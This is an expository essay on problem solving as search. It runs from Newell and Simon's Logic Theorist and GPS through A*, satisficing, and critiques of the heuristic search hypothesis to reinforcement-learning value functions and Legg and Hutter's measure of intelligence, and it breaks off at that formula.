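# Problem solving as search for the best path to a given goal

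## The parts of the model and the claims made for it

Problem solving as search is a model of thinking in which a solver starts from one situation, has a stock of moves that turn one situation into another, and looks for a sequence of moves that ends in a situation meeting a given goal. In a more demanding version, the solver looks for the best such sequence, which may be the shortest, the cheapest or the most valuable. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon developed the model in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation and the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. They wrote computer programs that proved theorems in logic, and they offered the same programs as theories of how people think. The model became a founding idea of artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology, and AI textbooks still teach it. Its critics come from cognitive science, design research and the philosophy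 of action. Few deny that it suits puzzles and route finding, but they doubt that it covers deciding what the problem is, what would count as solving it and what is worth wanting.

### The formal definition

*State Spaces*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the model in its modern form. A search problem consists of:

- a set of states, one of which is the start state. A state is a description of the situation at one point in the solving;
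- for each state, the actions available in it. The older literature calls these operators, or moves;
- a transition rule, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state;
- a goal test, which is true of some states and false of the rest;
- a criterion of quality, usually a cost for each action.

Write s₀ for the start state, T(s, a) for the state that action a produces in state s, and c(s, a) for the cost of taking a there. A solution is a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ such that s₁ = T(s₀, a₁), s₂ = T(s₁, a₂) and so on, and the last state sₙ passes the goal test. Its path cost is the sum

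C = c(s₀, a₁) + c(s₁, a₂) + … + c(sₙ₋₁, aₙ),

and a solution is optimal if no other solution has a lower C. Path value is the general name for a score on a whole sequence of states and actions; a path cost is a score to be made small.

A small route map illustrates all the parts of the model. Five one-way roads join four towns: S to A costs 1, S to B costs 4, A to B costs 2, A to G costs 6 and B to G costs 2. The states are the towns, the operators are the roads out of each town, the start is S, and the goal test is true only in G. Three routes lead from S to G. S–A–G costs 1 + 6 = 7, S–B–G costs 4 + 2 = 6, and S–A–B–G, which uses the most roads, costs the least at 1 + 2 + 2 = 5.

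What a state must include depends on the problem. If the car can run out of fuel, knowing that the driver is in B is no longer enough to tell whether the driver can go on to G, so the state must include both the town and the fuel left. Poole and Mackworth do the same with a video game in which a player collects four coins and burns a unit of fuel at each step. The state records the player's position, the fuel left and which coins the player has. Their rule is that a state must include everything needed to predict what an action will do and to apply the goal test. The modeller treats anything left out as irrelevant, such as the colour of the floor when a robot delivers parcels.

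This simplest version also assumes that the solver knows the whole map, always knows where it is and can recognise the goal, and that each action has one known effect. Textbooks relax these assumptions one at a time by introducing hidden states, actions that sometimes fail, and rewards and punishments in place of a goal. The objection that the real world is uncertain therefore applies only to the simplest version. The more serious objections concern the parts that all the extensions keep.

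### Where the model came from

The model grew out of the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in elementary symbolic logic. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) gave the program the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics, and then the first 52 theorems of the book's second chapter in their printed order. The program could reuse any theorem it had already proved. It proved 38 of the 52, about half of those in less than a minute each. The main exhaustive method they devised as an alternative would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to find proofs that the Logic Theorist found in minutes. The Logic Theorist was faster because it used heuristics, which are rules or bits of information that guide search toward promising moves without examining all of them.

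The General Problem Solver (GPS) followed in about 1957. Newell, Shaw and Simon presented it to an international computing congress in *Report on a general problem-solving program* (1959). GPS separated the general method from the facts of any particular task. The method, means-ends analysis, compares the current state with the goal, picks a difference, applies an operator known to reduce that kind of difference, and repeats. Many of its ideas came from transcripts of people thinking aloud while working on problems.

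In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture, printed in 1976, Newell and Simon illustrate the method with the equation AX + B = CX + D. The goal is an expression of the form X = E. The solver notices an unwanted CX on the right and subtracts it from both sides, does the same with the unwanted B on the left, and divides by the remaining coefficient, A − C, without any false starts.

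It goes so smoothly because of what somebody put in beforehand. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed five things that GPS required before it could go to work. The algebra problem supplies an example of each:

1. a description of the solution, or a test for recognising it (an expression of the form X = E that satisfies the original equation);
2. a set of terms for describing the start, the goal and the states between (sides, terms, coefficients);
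3. operators that change one state into another, with the conditions under which each applies (subtract the same quantity from both sides; divide both sides by the same quantity, unless it is zero);
4. a set of differences between states, with tests for detecting them (an X on the right, a constant on the left, a coefficient other than 1);
5. a table that connects each difference with the operators relevant to reducing it (subtraction for an unwanted term, division for a coefficient).

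The goal test, the descriptive terms and the operators belong to the formal definition. The differences and the table go beyond it, and they hold most of the know-how that keeps the search short. Whoever fills in the list has already decided what the problem is about, what would count as an answer and which features are worth noticing. This report calls that work framing. It covers everything that settles the representation (the particular choice of states and operators), the goal test and the path value, whether before or during the search. Most later objections to the model concern who does the framing and how. Simon argued early on that the world mostly presents ill-structured problems, which become well structured only when somebody prepares them for a solver.

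Newell and Simon's book *Human Problem Solving* (1972) turned this way of writing programs into a full psychological theory. Their article of the same title, which draws on the book's last chapter, distinguishes the task environment from the problem space. The task environment is the problem as an all-knowing observer would describe it. The problem space is the solver's own version, made up of the states and operators that this solver can consider, including the start and the goal. A state on the route map is a place, but in the psychological theory it is what the solver knows at a given moment, so a person can pass through many states without physically moving.

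Simon and Newell estimate that people work through a problem one step at a time, hold about seven symbols in short-term memory, need five or ten seconds to store a new one permanently, and visit only roughly ten states of knowledge a minute. With these limits, even a space of a few thousand states is effectively infinite, so success depends on which small part of it people search.

In their 1976 lecture, Newell and Simon made this a general law of "physical symbol systems", their term for machines of any material that store and transform symbols. They included both people and computers. Their heuristic search hypothesis holds that such a system solves problems by "generating and progressively modifying symbol structures until it produces a solution structure". The lecture defines stating a problem as designating a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and solving it as generating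 a candidate that passes the test.

Newell and Simon used the definition to answer a puzzle from Plato's *Meno*, in which Meno asks how Socrates can inquire into something he does not know, and how he would recognise it if he found it. They argued that a solver can have a test for the solution without having a generator that produces it at once. Anyone who has learned chess can recognise checkmate, although nobody has a procedure that simply produces winning strategies. This resolves the puzzle for chess, but only by assuming that the solver has a test from the outset, which is what Meno questioned.

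### Any solution, or the best one

The lecture's definition does not mention a best solution. The generator runs until a candidate passes. By that standard, S–A–G, with a path cost of 7, solves the problem of getting from S to G as fully as the route with a path cost of 5. The five inputs of GPS do not include path cost either. These early programs did what Simon called satisficing, which means stopping at a solution that is good enough.

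Requiring the best path changes how much information a solver needs before it may stop. A driver can tell that a route ends in G by looking at that route alone, but to tell whether a route of cost 6 is the best, she also has to know that no other route has a lower cost. One could write optimality into the test and leave the definition unchanged, but the test would then depend on all the other routes as well as the one being tested.

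The requirement that the path be the best one came from operations research, which looks for the lowest-cost schedule, allocation or route, and from decision theory, which ranks courses of action by their value. It was still marginal to the study of heuristic search in 1976, when Newell and Simon could point to only "a couple of theorems" about shortest paths. Poole and Mackworth now make the criterion of quality an explicit part of the problem. The criterion may accept any path to the goal, only the lowest-cost path, or any path whose cost is within, say, 10% of the lowest.

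A chess program's "best" move may be very different from the one that wins. Simon pointed out that the best move is well defined in principle, but that in practice a program maximises an approximate score for positions.

### Three different claims

People who hold that problem solving is search may mean that it can be described as search, that solvers actually carry out a search, or that an ideal reasoner would search. These claims are often made together, but evidence for one does little to support the others.

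The claim about description is that every problem can be expressed as states, operators, a goal test and perhaps a cost. This is easy to defend because the form is so permissive. After someone has written a sonnet or gone through a divorce, an observer can list the situations she went through as states, her actions as operators, and the situation in which she stopped as the goal. The result is a search problem with its solution, and the same method would have worked whatever she had done. A description made afterwards in this way cannot be wrong, so it predicts nothing. The claim becomes interesting only when somebody can write down the states and the goal test before the work starts.

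The heuristic search hypothesis is that people and machines actually solve problems by heuristic search. Newell and Simon compared it to the cell doctrine in biology, a short qualitative law that rests on evidence, with the details left for later research. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, went further and proposed that means-ends problem solving can characterise the structure of human cognition in general, though he thought the framework needed a notion of strength to account for variable behaviour and improvement with practice. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, regards heuristic search as the centrepiece of what psychologists know about how people solve unfamiliar problems, but calls the theory "seriously incomplete".

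The process claim is hard to test partly because "search" is used so broadly. Newell and Simon counted the algebra example as search although the solver never has to choose between paths. They also thought that a chess master's stock of some 50,000 familiar patterns could replace much of the searching. If the theory covers both going straight to the answer and recognising it on sight, it is hard to say what behaviour would count against it. The claim is easier to test when a researcher first specifies one person's problem space and one search strategy, then compares the path they predict with what the person did.

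The claim about ideal reasoning is that a perfect reasoner would choose the path of highest value, whatever people in fact do. Observations of people cannot refute this claim, but the ways people fall short of the ideal can be instructive. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that the chess players he studied followed one line of moves to a position they could judge, went back to the starting position, and set out again. Simon and Newell argued that it would be more efficient to keep a list of all the promising positions found so far and always continue from the best one. People do not do this, and Simon and Newell's explanation was that short-term memory cannot hold the list. The players' departure from the ideal therefore supports Simon and Newell's account of how people search.

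The result of a search also depends on the map and the goal it is given. If the road from A to B is missing from the map, even a flawless search returns the route of cost 6. In *Searching for Solutions*, the opening of their chapter on search, Poole and Mackworth observe that an agent programmed for one fixed set of goals would not adapt when its goals changed, and so would not be intelligent. Perfect reasoning may therefore require more than finding the best path to a given goal.

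### What it takes to model a problem well

In 1958, Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that a theory of problem solving should predict how a solver performs on specified tasks and explain which processes the solver uses. They also wanted it to account for side effects such as sudden insight, show how changes in the task or the solver change the behaviour, and explain how people acquire the skill. By this standard, the model has to predict the steps people take, the errors they make and the problems they find hard, not just redescribe their successes. It should also explain where its states, operators, goal test and costs come from, or its defenders should say that they take these as given.

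In 1958 Newell and colleagues treated the Logic Theorist's proofs as strong confirmation of their theory, partly because no rival could produce any. By 1970 Simon and Newell called such a demonstration only a first step, since a program explains human behaviour only to the extent that it reaches its answers by the processes people use. As Ohlsson restates their rule, an explanation of problem solving must itself be able to solve the problem, and its steps must match what the person did, down to some agreed level of detail.

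Their best case for predicting steps is a puzzle in which each letter stands for a different digit: DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, with the hint that D = 5. There are 362,880 ways of assigning the other nine digits, and a person who tried five a minute would need weeks. Many people finish in ten minutes or less, and they fill in the letters in roughly the same order. Simon and Newell explain the order by a heuristic, which is to work on the most constrained column first:

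- The right-hand column gives 5 + 5 = 10, so T = 0 with 1 to carry.
- In the column O + E = O, the letter E must add nothing to the final digit, so E is 0 without a carry or 9 with one. T has taken 0, hence E = 9.
- R is odd, because it comes from L + L + 1, and it is greater than 5, because the leftmost column gives R = 5 + G + 1. As E has taken 9, R = 7.
- From there A = 4, L = 8 and G = 1 follow by arithmetic, and only 6, 3 and 2 remain for N, B and O.

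A solver who used this heuristic without error would have to proceed in about this order, and people do. The heuristic therefore predicts the order rather than just redescribing it after the fact.

The model's record on difficulty is more mixed. The Logic Theorist proved Theorem 2.12 of *Principia* in about ten seconds with the earlier theorems in memory, but failed without them. Given only Theorem 2.03 as a hint, it took fifteen minutes. Newell and colleagues remarked that hints and the order of problems affect people in the same way, but the comparison was qualitative, and they had no human data on the same problems. The size of a problem space is a poor measure of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With five discs there are only 243 arrangements, but most people find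 the puzzle very hard. They manage DONALD + GERALD, which has 362,880. Difficulty depends on whether the solver has found a good heuristic, so the model is incomplete without an account of who finds which heuristic. The model accounts for errors even less well. Simon and Newell derived the order of the letters for a processor that makes no mistakes, and they noted that real people need ways of backing up that the structure of the task does not predict.

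Simon and Newell themselves reported the criticism that researchers had tested the theory in detail on only three kinds of task (chess, logic and letter arithmetic), and that it explained behaviour only after somebody had postulated the problem space. It did not explain, for example, why a person faced with three names in a column thinks of arithmetic at all. Simon and Newell replied that they had only "fragmentary and conjectural answers". They did reject a stronger form of the complaint, that the real problem solving is over once the solver has a space to search. If that were so, anyone who had just done one chess problem would find a second trivial, and people do not. This is a good reply, and it shows that searching is real work. The original criticism still stands, because researchers usually inferred each subject's problem space from a transcript of that subject thinking aloud.

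## Finding a path, and what it costs to find the best one

### Two searches on the route map

The three routes from S to G are few enough to compare by eye. On a larger map, a solver has to choose which town to look at next, and a rough estimate of each town's distance from the goal helps. Suppose the driver estimates the remaining distance to G as 4 from S, 3 from A and 2 from B. The true shortest distances are 5, 4 and 2, so her estimates are too low by 1 for S and A and correct for B.

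The simplest way to use these estimates is greedy search, which always continues from the town that seems nearest to the goal. Roads from S lead to A, with an estimate of 3, and to B, with an estimate of 2. Greedy search picks B, takes the road to G and stops. The route S–B–G costs 6. Greedy search misses the best route because it ignores the cost of 4 to reach B.

A* (pronounced "A star") uses both distances. For each town n it adds g(n), the cost of the cheapest route it has found so far from the start to n, and h(n), the estimated cost from n to the goal:

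f(n) = g(n) + h(n).

It then expands the town with the lowest f, meaning it follows each road out of that town and works out g and f for the town at the other end.

| Step | Town with the lowest f | Towns waiting afterwards, with g + h = f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | A: 1 + 3 = 4; B: 4 + 2 = 6 |
| 2 | A | B: 3 + 2 = 5; G: 7 + 0 = 7 |
| 3 | B | G: 5 + 0 = 5 |
| 4 | G | the search stops |

At the second step, A* finds a lower-cost path to B, through A, and lowers g(B) from 4 to 3. By then it has also found a path to G with a cost of 7, but it keeps searching because f(B) is 5, so a path through B might cost less. The search ends only when G has the lowest f, and it returns S–A–B–G at a cost of 5.

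### Why A* finds the best path

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael developed A* at the Stanford Research Institute. In *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (1968), they wanted to join two traditions. Mathematicians had methods that guaranteed the lowest-cost path, but they paid little attention to how much computing these took. Builders of heuristic programs used knowledge of the problem to reduce computing, but usually without that guarantee. A* provides it on the main condition that the estimate h(n) never exceeds the true remaining cost.

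The proof is short. Let K be the cost of the best path.

1. Until A* stops, some town on the best path is always waiting for expansion with the correct g. At the beginning this town is S. Whenever A* expands a town on the best path that has the correct g, the next town on that path gets the correct g too.
2. The f of this waiting town is its true cost so far plus an estimate that is not too high. It therefore cannot exceed K.
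3. A more expensive route to the goal has an f equal to its full cost, since nothing remains to estimate, and this is more than K. A* always turns to the waiting town first, so it cannot stop with the more expensive route.

The search must also end. Hart and colleagues ensured this by requiring every road to cost at least some fixed positive amount, so no path can continue forever with a total cost below K.

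An estimate that is too high can make A* miss the best path. If the driver thought that A was 7 units from G, A would get an f of 1 + 7 = 8. A* would then prefer B, whose f is 6, find a path of length 6 through B to G, and stop without looking beyond A.

Safe estimates that help the search have to come from knowledge of the problem. For real roads, Hart and colleagues suggested the airline distance, since no road between two cities can be shorter. An estimate of zero everywhere is also safe, but it doesn't help, because A* then works outward from the start in order of cost. On the small map, A* expands S, A and B with either zero estimates or the driver's. But if the map also has a town C, 1 unit from S in the wrong direction and with an estimated 6 still to go, A* with zero estimates expands C before it reaches G. With the driver's estimates, C has an f of 7, so A* reaches G without expanding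 it.

Hart and colleagues also proved that A* needs no more expansions than any other method that guarantees the best path and has no better information, apart from differences in how the methods break ties. The proof adds a consistency condition, which is that the estimate never falls by more than the cost of the move just made. The result only compares A* with other methods, though, and even the fewest expansions that guarantee the best path may be far too many.

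### How the work grows

If each state leads to B new ones and the solver looks D moves ahead, the search tree has about B^D branches at its far end. With ten choices at each move, six moves give a million branches and seven give ten million, so a computer ten times as fast can look only one move further ahead in the same time. Reducing the number of choices helps much more. With five choices at each move instead of ten, six moves give 15,625 branches instead of a million.

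Better estimates reduce the number of branches a solver has to follow. Ira Pohl proved in 1977 that if the estimates are never wrong by more than a fixed amount, the work of A* grows only in proportion to the length of the solution, instead of exploding. His proof assumed that there is just one goal state and that no two paths lead to the same state. Helmert and Röger (2008), in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, pointed out that the standard test problems for planning programs break these assumptions, and worked out how the work of A* grows on such problems.

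In one study, A* used estimates that were almost perfect, always the true remaining distance minus a small constant. In one problem, Gripper, a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. With four balls, the shortest plan has 11 steps, and if the estimates are one step too low, A* must expand at least 125 states. With 16 balls and the same error, the shortest plan has 47 steps, and A* must expand at least 5,046,269 states.

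The search explodes because the robot can carry the balls in any order, so a vast number of half-finished arrangements each lie on some shortest plan. In each of these states, the steps taken plus the estimated steps remaining add up to 46, one fewer than the shortest plan needs. A* has to expand them all before it can rule out a 46-step plan. Once the estimates are three steps too low, A* must expand nearly every state the robot can reach, and it has almost no advantage over a search that uses no estimates.

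The same growth occurs in a block-stacking problem where the task is to move the top block of a tower to the bottom. With estimates one step too low, A* must expand at least 32 states for a tower of five blocks and more than 103 million for a tower of fifteen. Helmert and Röger measured the effect on published test problems and found clear growth for Gripper and a set of lift-scheduling problems, but less conclusive results for block stacking and logistics.

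A planner that accepts any working plan solved all 20 standard Gripper problems in a few milliseconds, but neither of two leading optimal planners could solve more than eight. Helmert and Röger concluded that finding the best plan may be easy and that the hard part is proving no shorter one exists. The driver on the route map faced the same difficulty on a small scale.

These results apply to programs that rely only on expanding states and on safe estimates. A program that recognises that the balls are interchangeable can solve Gripper problems of any size with modest effort, because it no longer has to consider every order separately. But treating different states as equivalent changes how the program represents the problem.

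### Good enough

A solver can also save work by accepting a path that may not be the best. Weighted A*, another of Pohl's ideas, multiplies the estimate by a factor w of at least 1, so that f′(n) = g(n) + w·h(n). *Faster Than Weighted A\** (2008) explains that this makes the search greedier and often faster, and that the path it returns costs at most w times as much as the best one. On the route map with w = 4, A scores 1 + 12 = 13 and B scores 4 + 8 = 12, so the search goes through B. It returns the route of cost 6, which is within the guaranteed limit of 4 × 5 = 20.

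In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), written before any of these algorithms existed, Simon made a more general case for accepting less than the best option. He criticized the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows nearly everything relevant about his surroundings, has stable preferences, and can calculate which available action will satisfy them best. Simon thought real people and firms fell far short of this, and he proposed a rule that needs far less knowledge. The chooser has an aspiration level, a line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory results, and accepts the first option that reaches it. He later called this satisficing.

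One of his examples is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. To satisfice, the seller only has to compare the present offer with $15,000, whereas getting the best price would require knowing what every future buyer would offer, or at least how likely each offer was. Treating $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory would be irrational if the seller had both offers at once. But offers usually come one at a time, so the seller has to choose between a known $16,000 and whatever may turn up later.

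Defenders of optimising can reply that the satisficer is really an optimiser who has taken into account the time, money and effort of looking further. Sometimes this is right. If a seller knows roughly what offers to expect and what each week of waiting costs, she can calculate when to stop. But this calculation takes effort and requires more information than the original choice did. If she must also work out the best amount of effort to put into it, she faces the same question again. At some point she has to stop without having proved that it was the best time to do so.

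Schilirò (2018) connects satisficing with another of Simon's ideas, procedural rationality, which concerns the thinking that leads to a decision. On this view, a driver who searches sensibly and settles for a route of cost 6 may be just as rational as one who finds the route of cost 5. This weakens the claim that an ideal reasoner always takes the path of highest value, at least for reasoners whose thinking takes time and effort.

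Satisficing still requires someone to set the aspiration level. A driver who will accept any route of cost 6 or less can stop at S–B–G, but one who insists on 4 or less will search the whole map without finding a route. Simon's answer was that the level changes with experience, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find. That explains how a level changes, but not which results a person counts as success in the first place. Newell and Simon faced this problem when they assessed twenty years of work on heuristic search, and remarked that one can guarantee success by setting aspiration levels low.

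### Means-ends analysis, step by step

A* measures how far a state is from the goal. Means-ends analysis also asks in what way the two differ, and uses the answer to choose the next move. Newell and Simon's algebra example shows how much this can save. To solve AX + B = CX + D, one could generate numbers and substitute each for X until the two sides agree. For 5X + 3 = 2X + 15, trying 0, 1, 2 and so on works at the fifth attempt. If the answer were a fraction, trying whole numbers would go on for ever. Means-ends analysis instead compares the form of the equation with the form of a solution, X = E, and removes one difference at a time:

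| Difference from X = E | Move | General result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| an X term on the right | subtract CX from both sides | (A − C)X + B = D | 3X + 3 = 15 |
| a constant on the left | subtract B from both sides | (A − C)X = D − B | 3X = 12 |
| a coefficient on X | divide both sides by A − C | X = (D − B)/(A − C) | X = 4 |

Two kinds of information guide these steps. The first is the same for all such equations: every permitted move leaves the solution unchanged. The second changes at each step, as the solver notices how the current equation still differs from the desired form. Together they reduce the branching factor to 1, so the solver explores only one branch of the tree of possibilities.

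The method depends on the table that links differences with moves, and the table here doesn't cover the case where A equals C. In that case, the last step would divide by zero, and the equation has either no solution or infinitely many, so the solver needs another rule.

In many problems the move that would remove a difference is not yet available. The solver then makes it a subgoal to create the conditions for that move. Öllinger and Goel (2010), in *Problem Solving*, trace this in the Tower of Hanoi with three discs, which have to go from peg A to peg C:

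- The large disc must go to C, but the medium disc is on top of it. The solver makes moving the medium disc a subgoal.
- The small disc is on top of the medium disc, so moving the small disc becomes a further subgoal. The solver can do this at once, and puts it on C.
- The medium disc can now go to B.
- The small disc is blocking C, so the solver moves it to B, on top of the medium disc.
- The large disc goes to C, and the solver turns to the remaining two.

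According to Öllinger and Goel, most people begin this puzzle by moving the small disc to the middle peg, reasoning that peg C must stay free for the large disc. This is sensible but does not look far enough ahead, and they later have to move backwards or end up building the tower on the wrong peg.

### How people search

Newell and Simon first thought that people apply means-ends analysis to every kind of problem. A river-crossing puzzle gave evidence against this. Three missionaries and three cannibals (in another version, hobbits and orcs) have to cross in a boat that holds two. If the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they eat them.

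At one point in the solution, the number of people on the far bank is a misleading measure of progress, though it is the natural one to use. After five crossings, two missionaries and two cannibals can be safely across, with one of each left behind. Somebody must row the boat back. If one person goes alone, or if two cannibals go, some missionaries end up outnumbered. If the two missionaries go, they undo the last crossing. The only way forward is for a missionary and a cannibal to return together, which cuts the number on the far bank from four to two. Ohlsson uses this kind of misleading count to explain why very clever people can be stuck on the puzzle for minutes.

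The psychologist James Greeno studied the puzzle in 1974 and found that GPS did not explain well how people solve it. According to Ohlsson's summary of his findings, people built the solution from short runs of correct moves, looking forward from where they were, rather than working through a stack of subgoals that steadily reduced the difference from the goal. This counts against means-ends analysis as a universal human strategy, but not against heuristic search in general, because trying short runs of promising moves is also heuristic search.

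Newell and Simon report that the chess programs of their day sometimes grew search trees of a million branches or more, whereas grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. The grandmasters searched less mainly because they considered very few moves at each point, rather than because they looked less far ahead. If both look six moves ahead, a tree with a million branches has ten candidates at every move, while a tree with a hundred has only about two.

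A player must already know a great deal to ignore eight moves out of ten safely. Newell and Simon attributed much of a master's skill to a stock of some 50,000 familiar patterns and the actions each one suggests. Recognising a pattern can replace search because the master has learned from earlier experience what to do in such positions. For example, a master who sees that a king is in a weak position does not have to discover by trial which attacks are worth considering. The figure of 50,000 is a rough estimate, and it does not explain how the master came to learn these patterns and ignore countless others.

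Newell and Simon concluded that search is fundamental to intelligence, but that the amount of search does not measure the amount of intelligence. A problem is hard if it *would* take a lot of search without the right knowledge. A solver who knows enough can go straight to the answer, as in the algebra example. Solvers have to search only where their knowledge runs out.

This also means that intelligence depends partly on the problem. If solutions were scattered at random, no solver could do better than any other except by luck. The problem space must have some order, and the solver must be able to detect that order and use it to decide what to try next. Newell and Simon listed three ways to make more use of this order. One is to recognize patterns. Another is to carry information from one part of the search to another, so that a chess program that has traced a weakness to a particular move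 doesn't have to rediscover it in every position that follows. The third is to choose a better problem space, which they illustrated with a puzzle about covering a mutilated checkerboard with tiles.

Newell and Simon were too pessimistic about sheer computing power. In 1976 they thought experience had shown brute-force search to be a much less promising route to good chess than it had once seemed. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching on an enormous scale, though it also relied on other methods. *Searching State Space*, a set of lecture notes from Temple University, lists its parallel processing alongside databases of openings and endgames and a complicated function, designed by experts, for judging positions. The match supports Newell and Simon's more general point that the amount of search does not show how strong a player is, since Kasparov and Deep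 Blue played at a similar level although Deep Blue searched vastly more.

### What remains of the theory

According to Ohlsson, questions about problem solving had stopped driving research on higher thought by the early 1990s. Ohlsson, who was trained in Newell and Simon's methods, explained in 2012 what had gone wrong.

The search for one general strategy had failed. The General Problem Solver (GPS) was meant to supply that strategy, but people often do something else, such as working forward, taking whatever step looks like an improvement, or reasoning by analogy with an earlier problem. GPS was also less general than its name suggests, because researchers had to write a new table of differences and operators for each kind of task. Psychologists could not say that people learn the table from experience, since the theory was supposed to explain how people solve problems they have no experience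 with.

Newell and Simon then looked for generality in the machinery of the mind, such as the limits of memory, and allowed strategies to vary from task to task. Ohlsson thinks this research has been successful but explains little about problem solving in particular. It deals with processes that last a fraction of a second and underlie all thought. He writes that problem solving becomes invisible at that scale, "like an elephant viewed from one inch away."

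The method was also slow. Ohlsson estimated that turning the transcript of one attempt at a problem into a program that reproduced the person's steps could take 10 to 30 hours. It produced convincing explanations of single attempts, but different people solved the same problem in different ways, and nobody found a good way to combine the explanations into general laws.

Ohlsson nevertheless keeps heuristic search at the centre of the theory. He argues that no data contradict it and that none are ever likely to. When a problem is unfamiliar, some choices will be wrong, and a solver whose choice turns out badly can only try something else or give up. Any solver that succeeds must therefore be able to make tentative choices, judge the results and vary its approach. These are the main components of heuristic search, so Ohlsson regards it as necessary for any system that solves unfamiliar problems.

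This argument protects the theory at a price. If every possible solver of unfamiliar problems searches, then learning that people search tells us little about people. The informative part has to be which moves they consider, in what order, and how they judge the results. Ohlsson sees this, and he divides what is missing into five questions:

1. How do people perceive a problem at the outset, and how do they come to see it differently when they get stuck?
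2. How do the relevant actions come to mind, out of the hundreds or thousands that an adult can perform? People tend to think only of the usual uses of an object, which makes it hard to see, for example, that a pair of pliers could serve as the weight of a pendulum.
3. Where does the main goal come from? Faced with the same astronomical observations, one person tries to reconcile them with circular orbits and another tries to find the true shape of the orbits.
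4. Why do people prefer some moves to others in a problem they have never met? Asked to connect nine dots arranged in a square with four straight lines, they draw almost all their first lines inside the square, although nothing in the instructions requires it.
5. How do people work out, for a new problem, whether a step has brought them closer to the goal? Counting heads on the far bank of the river is a reasonable first attempt, and it fails.

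The first three questions are about where a problem space comes from, and the last two are about the origin of a search strategy. Ohlsson accepts that research on perception, memory and judgment may answer all five, in which case there might be no separate theory of problem solving to discover. He thinks this is unlikely, because some phenomena, such as getting stuck and then suddenly seeing a problem in a new way, matter much more in problem solving than elsewhere.

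His fifth question concerns only progress toward the goal. It doesn't address how a solver should choose between two courses of action that both reach the goal, when one is quick but unpleasant and the other is slow but interesting.

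## Giving a value to a whole course of action

To choose between a quick, unpleasant route and a slow, interesting one, a solver needs a score that covers everything that happens on the way as well as the arrival. One such score is path cost, which was 5 for S–A–B–G, 6 for S–B–G and 7 for S–A–G. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error, instead uses rewards, which can be positive or negative.

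Suppose that arriving in G is worth 10 to the driver and each unit of road subtracts 1. The three routes are then worth 5, 4 and 3. If the road from A to G runs along the coast and she values the view at 3, the value of S–A–G rises to 6 and it becomes the best route, although it is still the longest. She can choose by comparing these totals only after she has decided that the view is worth three units of road.

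### Reward now and reward later

Some activities have no natural end, and their rewards may add up to infinity. The usual remedy is to multiply each later reward by a further discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

V = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.95. A reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it is ten steps ahead and just over 0.004 if it is a hundred steps ahead. The agent's effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 steps here, so it hardly plans further ahead than that.

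The choice of γ can decide which of two agents is better. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step. A second explores for 80 steps, earning only 0.2 a step, and then earns 1.0 a step for ever. After 100 steps the first agent has 90 and the second has 36, but the second overtakes it after step 640. The first agent's discounted total is higher with γ = 0.95 (18 against about 4.3), while the second's is higher with γ = 0.999 (about 938 against 900). Discounting doesn't solve the problem of weighing the near future against the distant one, as Legg and Hutter admit, because somebody still has to choose γ.

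### When the outcome is uncertain

If actions have uncertain results, a fixed list of moves is no longer enough. The solver needs a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every state it might end up in. The mathematician Richard Bellman found a way to calculate the value of the best policy one state at a time:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The value of a state is therefore the largest sum, over the available actions, of the expected reward and the discounted expected value of the next state.

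Suppose each road on the route map gives a negative reward equal to its length, with no discounting. One can then work backwards from G. V(G) is 0 and V(B) is −2. From A, the direct road gives −6 and the route through B gives −2 − 2 = −4, so V(A) is −4. The same method gives −5 for V(S). With the signs reversed, these values are the true distances to G that A* had to estimate.

Now suppose the road from B to G floods half the time, and a flood raises its cost from 2 to 10. Its average cost is then 6, so V(B) falls to −6. The direct road from A to G now costs less than the detour through B, which averages 8, so the best route becomes S–A–G, at a cost of 7.

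Averaging costs is not always what the driver wants. If a ferry leaves G after 6 units of time and she cares only about catching it, S–A–G is useless to her, while S–A–B–G takes 5 units on a dry day and gives her an even chance. Expected utility theory handles this by giving a utility u to each complete history, meaning everything that happens from beginning to end, and averaging the utilities:

U = p₁u(h₁) + p₂u(h₂) + …

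If catching the ferry is worth 1 and missing it 0, S–A–B–G has an expected utility of ½ and S–A–G has 0.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now*, claim that the central problem of reinforcement learning can be directly formulated as a search for the optimal path to a goal state. This is true of the route map without floods. With floods, there is no single path to find, so the agent needs a policy that may lead along different paths. An agent that collects rewards forever also has no goal state. Reinforcement learning keeps the states, the moves and the maximising, but replaces the goal test with a running total of rewards.

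### Intelligence as average reward

Legg and Hutter used this running score to define intelligence in general. Informally, they say intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Testing an agent on many goals requires a way to tell it each goal. Building the goal into the agent would limit it to one, and explaining the goal in words would require it to understand language. They therefore gave the agent a reward signal that indicates how good its current situation is, much as a trainer gives a dog treats. In a narrow sense every such agent has the same goal, which is to get reward, but what it must do to get that reward depends on the environment.

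Their measure is a weighted sum of the agent's expected total reward in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

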